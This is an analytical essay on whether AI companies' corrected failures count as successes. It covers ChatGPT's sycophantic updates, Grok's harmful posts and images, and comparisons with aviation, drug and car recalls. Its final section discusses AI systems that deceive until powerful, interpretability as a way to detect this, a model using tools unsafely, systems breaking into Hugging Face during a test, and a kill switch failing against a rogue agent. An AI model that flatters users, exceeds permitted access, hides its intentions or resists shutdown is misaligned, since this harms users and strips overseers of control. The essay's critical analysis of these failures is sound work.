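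Whether a lesson justified the harm also depends on whether the company could have learned it with less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full release harms 200 people and the company learns something that spares 1,000 people later. If a release to 1% of users would have harmed two people and taught the company the same thing, the harm to the other 198 was unnecessary. A small release can miss a rare harm altogether, so a less harmful way to learn isn't always available. With HH it was, because a short test for flattery would have taught the company the same lesson without harming anyone.

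### What people saw coming

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

This alarmed Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Some, including Krueger, thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together,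 and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In late 2025 it was preparing to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

More warnings followed. In 2021 a researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. In 2023 Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. That started another discussion inside OpenAI, about how such models might manipulate people. In 2024 some outside testers of a new, more humanlike voice for ChatGPT told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

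Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The increase may well have been recent, but Replika's users had shown five years earlier that people would confide in a chatbot and come to depend on it.

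Narayanan and Kapoor are more forgiving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, even though people had long discussed chatbots and mental health, including in a book of their own. They argue that expecting some effect on mental health is different from predicting which effect it will be and how to avoid it. They also mention that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which in their view had not happened by September 2025. Remembering only the warnings that came true makes foresight seem easier than it is.

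This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI should have predicted Allan Brooks's particular delusion, but it does little to defend the launch, because a company only needs to know the kind of fault to test for it. By April 2025 OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, a competitor's example to follow and complaints from its staff. Bing had also shown what could go wrong in long conversations, and OpenAI later admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in them.

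The evidence that the harm was foreseeable is at least as strong for Grok. Tay had shown in 2016 what some people would do with a public chatbot, and seven months before the flood of images, 404 Media reported that Grok was undressing women in photos.

### Four questions about success

Someone who calls a corrected failure a success could mean that people found the fault, that they found it soon enough, that the harm was acceptable, or that the lesson prevented the next failure. Some of these can be true of an episode while others are false. Most of the conclusions below are judgements, and some have little evidence behind them.

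| Episode | Did anyone find the fault? | Soon enough? | Was the harm acceptable? | Did the lesson prevent the next failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, April 2025 | Yes, staff before launch and users after it | No, since staff had noticed before launch | Hard to defend, though its size is unknown | Partly |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 to February 2026 | Yes, gradually | No | No, once the company knew | Partly |
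| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Yes, within hours | Soon enough to limit the harm, but not to prevent it | No | Only in part |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Yes, months earlier | No | No | No |

The optimists' best evidence is that every fault in the table was discovered. But people outside the companies deserve much of the credit. Users on X and Reddit described HH's flattery before OpenAI had reached a conclusion, and journalists kept finding images that Grok should no longer have been able to make. The companies deserve credit for responding, though responding is easier when complaints are public and embarrassing.

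How quickly a fault must be corrected depends on how quickly it does harm. Delusions usually take weeks to build, so removing HH after five days probably cut many of them short, though it may have been too late for someone who had stopped taking medication on the Saturday. The delay with GPT-4o is much harder to excuse. The version that OpenAI restored in April stayed the default for over three more months, longer than many of the reported crises took to develop. A sexualised image wrongs the woman in it as soon as Grok publishes it, so even a repair within an hour would have come too late for many women, and X took more than two weeks.

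Judging whether the harm was acceptable requires weighing it against the benefits of each release. HH offered better answers about science and coding, but people could have had those a little later without the flattery. GPT-4o has a better defence, because some lonely users seem to have benefited from its warmth. But by the end of April 2025 OpenAI's chief executive had publicly called the recent versions too flattering. From then on, the company was knowingly accepting a risk on behalf of people who mostly didn't know about it. Grok posted praise of Hitler for 16 hours, and its maker learned very little from this that wasn't already widely known from Tay.

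It is hardest to tell whether a lesson prevented the next failure, because a failure that never happens leaves little evidence. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare visible example. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for holding the model back and for saying so loudly. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, which is encouraging if it means blocking a bad model has become routine.

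OpenAI learned less from HH about GPT-4o itself. It built a better model, GPT-5, but restored GPT-4o within days when users complained.

xAI's repairs have been narrower still. Publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" replies did not prevent the July fault, and removing the old instructions in July did not stop users from steering Grok's public posts a year later. Each repair closed one route, but it remained too easy for a few words to change what Grok published to the world.

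### Planes, medicines and cars

Chaudhry exaggerated in telling Nolan that no other industry could get away with what OpenAI does. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and that nobody held carmakers responsible for safety in the first few decades of motoring.

Their own comparison with self-driving cars is more hopeful. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They think the safer company won largely because it was safer. With chatbots, the market favoured less safe models. Users preferred HH in the A/B test, and thousands protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away. Unlike a passenger in a car crash, a person in a delusional spiral may not recognise the harm and may even be the company's most satisfied customer.

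Narayanan and Kapoor see the same difficulty in social media. When a vehicle causes harm, it is usually clear what failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers are still arguing about whether the product caused the harm. ChatGPT's part in a delusion is similarly hard to establish. Grok's images are more like the vehicle case, because anyone could see the images and which account had posted them.

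David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn of 2026, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, where he wrote that the AI labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than those industries. The article adds that both industries learned their lessons from disasters that killed thousands of people. Aviation is therefore an awkward example for anyone who opposes trial and error, because flying became safe largely through investigators studying each crash and publishing what they found so every airline could learn from it.

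Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide only after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. The grounding prevented a third crash while Boeing fixed the fault, but hardly anyone would call the whole episode a success, because the first crash had given a warning. The GPT-4o period resembles this episode more than HH does. Boeing could not put the plane back into service until regulators agreed, whereas xAI decided by itself to turn Grok's public account back on after four days.

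Drug withdrawals can be slower still. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial had a comparison group, so Merck knew what was wrong with the drug when it withdrew it. OpenAI's five days looks excellent by comparison, but the company withdrew HH without publishing any measure of the harm, so outsiders can't tell whether the speed saved many people or hardly any.

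The best comparison for a chatbot is a recalled car. Owners have to bring their cars in, and many never do, while OpenAI could replace HH for everyone in about a day. But a carmaker has to write to the owners, and OpenAI sent no such letter to HH's users.

All these comparisons are weakened by how often chatbots change. A particular model of aircraft stays much the same for years, so each safe flight is some evidence that the next will be safe. A chatbot's maker may change it every few weeks, and a good record with one version is much weaker evidence about its replacement. But the right amount of caution depends on how bad the failure could be, so it would be unreasonable to require a nuclear reactor's paperwork for a change that only makes a chatbot use fewer bullet points.

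### Failures that nobody could reverse

OpenAI could fix HH because it still controlled the computers that HH ran on. Some people fear that a future AI system could act against its makers' wishes, and that they would be unable to stop it or roll it back. People draw opposite conclusions about this danger from the record of failures and repairs so far.

The optimistic argument is that people will notice dangerous systems while those systems are still weak. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with something important. They expect organisations to demand good behaviour in minor tasks before handing over major ones. A system could behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an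 engineering problem that developers can work on, with AI's help, by examining the system's internal workings.

Robinson disagrees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he wants new science to ensure that they make safe choices "when we aren't looking", a phrase quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

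In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained why observing a model from the outside might not be enough. He wrote that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and do not know in detail why a system does what it does. Interpretability is the attempt to find out by studying the system's internal workings. Developers can look for deception by talking to a model, but he compared this to asking people whether they are terrorists. He thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, while a reliable "MRI for AI" might take five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

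Amodei describes an early experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is promising, but the teams knew there was a fault to find.

In October 2026 *The Beauty of Something Grown* described interpretability as "very far from being solved", though it welcomed a new result by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. If so, models are much easier to read than many researchers had feared. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Mowshowitz called the result an important update but did not think it showed that interpretability would soon be solved. Researchers could know what most of the neurons do and still not know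 whether the model will lie.

HH is weaker support for the optimists than it looks. OpenAI corrected it quickly because the flattery was so blatant that users complained within a day. GG was less blatant, and OpenAI kept it for months. In these few cases, the less obvious fault lasted much longer, and anything a model was hiding would be less obvious than either.

OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, not after years of good service to customers. This weakens another of the optimists' assumptions, that a system has to earn people's trust before it can do serious damage. Tom's Hardware also mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Neither incident was a catastrophe, and people were still around to learn from both, but they show that a system can cause trouble during development and that switching it off may not work the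 first time.

If companies had corrected 20 serious failures and none had been irreversible, the true share of irreversible failures could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. That estimate also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, but more capable systems may fail in new ways. OpenAI warns in its own statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

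These episodes give pessimists little support either. Testers could tell that HH flattered people by talking to it, and xAI could find out that Grok was undressing women in images without examining the model's internals. Each company understood its product well enough, or easily could have, and released it or kept it running anyway. That is a different danger from the one Amodei describes, and better interpretability would not remove it, because a company that fully understood its model's internals could still give more weight to an A/B test.

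A company that was careless about flattery may still be careful about other risks. In April 2025, OpenAI already had tests for severe risks that could block a launch. Customers enjoyed being flattered, but few want an agent that lies about the work it has done, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was in the company's interest as well as the public's. A dangerous model that people love would be more worrying, and GPT-4o has shown how hard it can be to withdraw such a model.

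OpenAI accepts that there are limits to learning by trial and error. In its early 2025 statement, it allowed that the risks of some future model might outweigh the benefits. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself. In September 2026 it wrote that AI should not improve itself with full autonomy "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). Robinson and Amodei would presumably agree with that. The dispute is over whether a company can recognise, before it runs a system, that it won't be able to correct that system.
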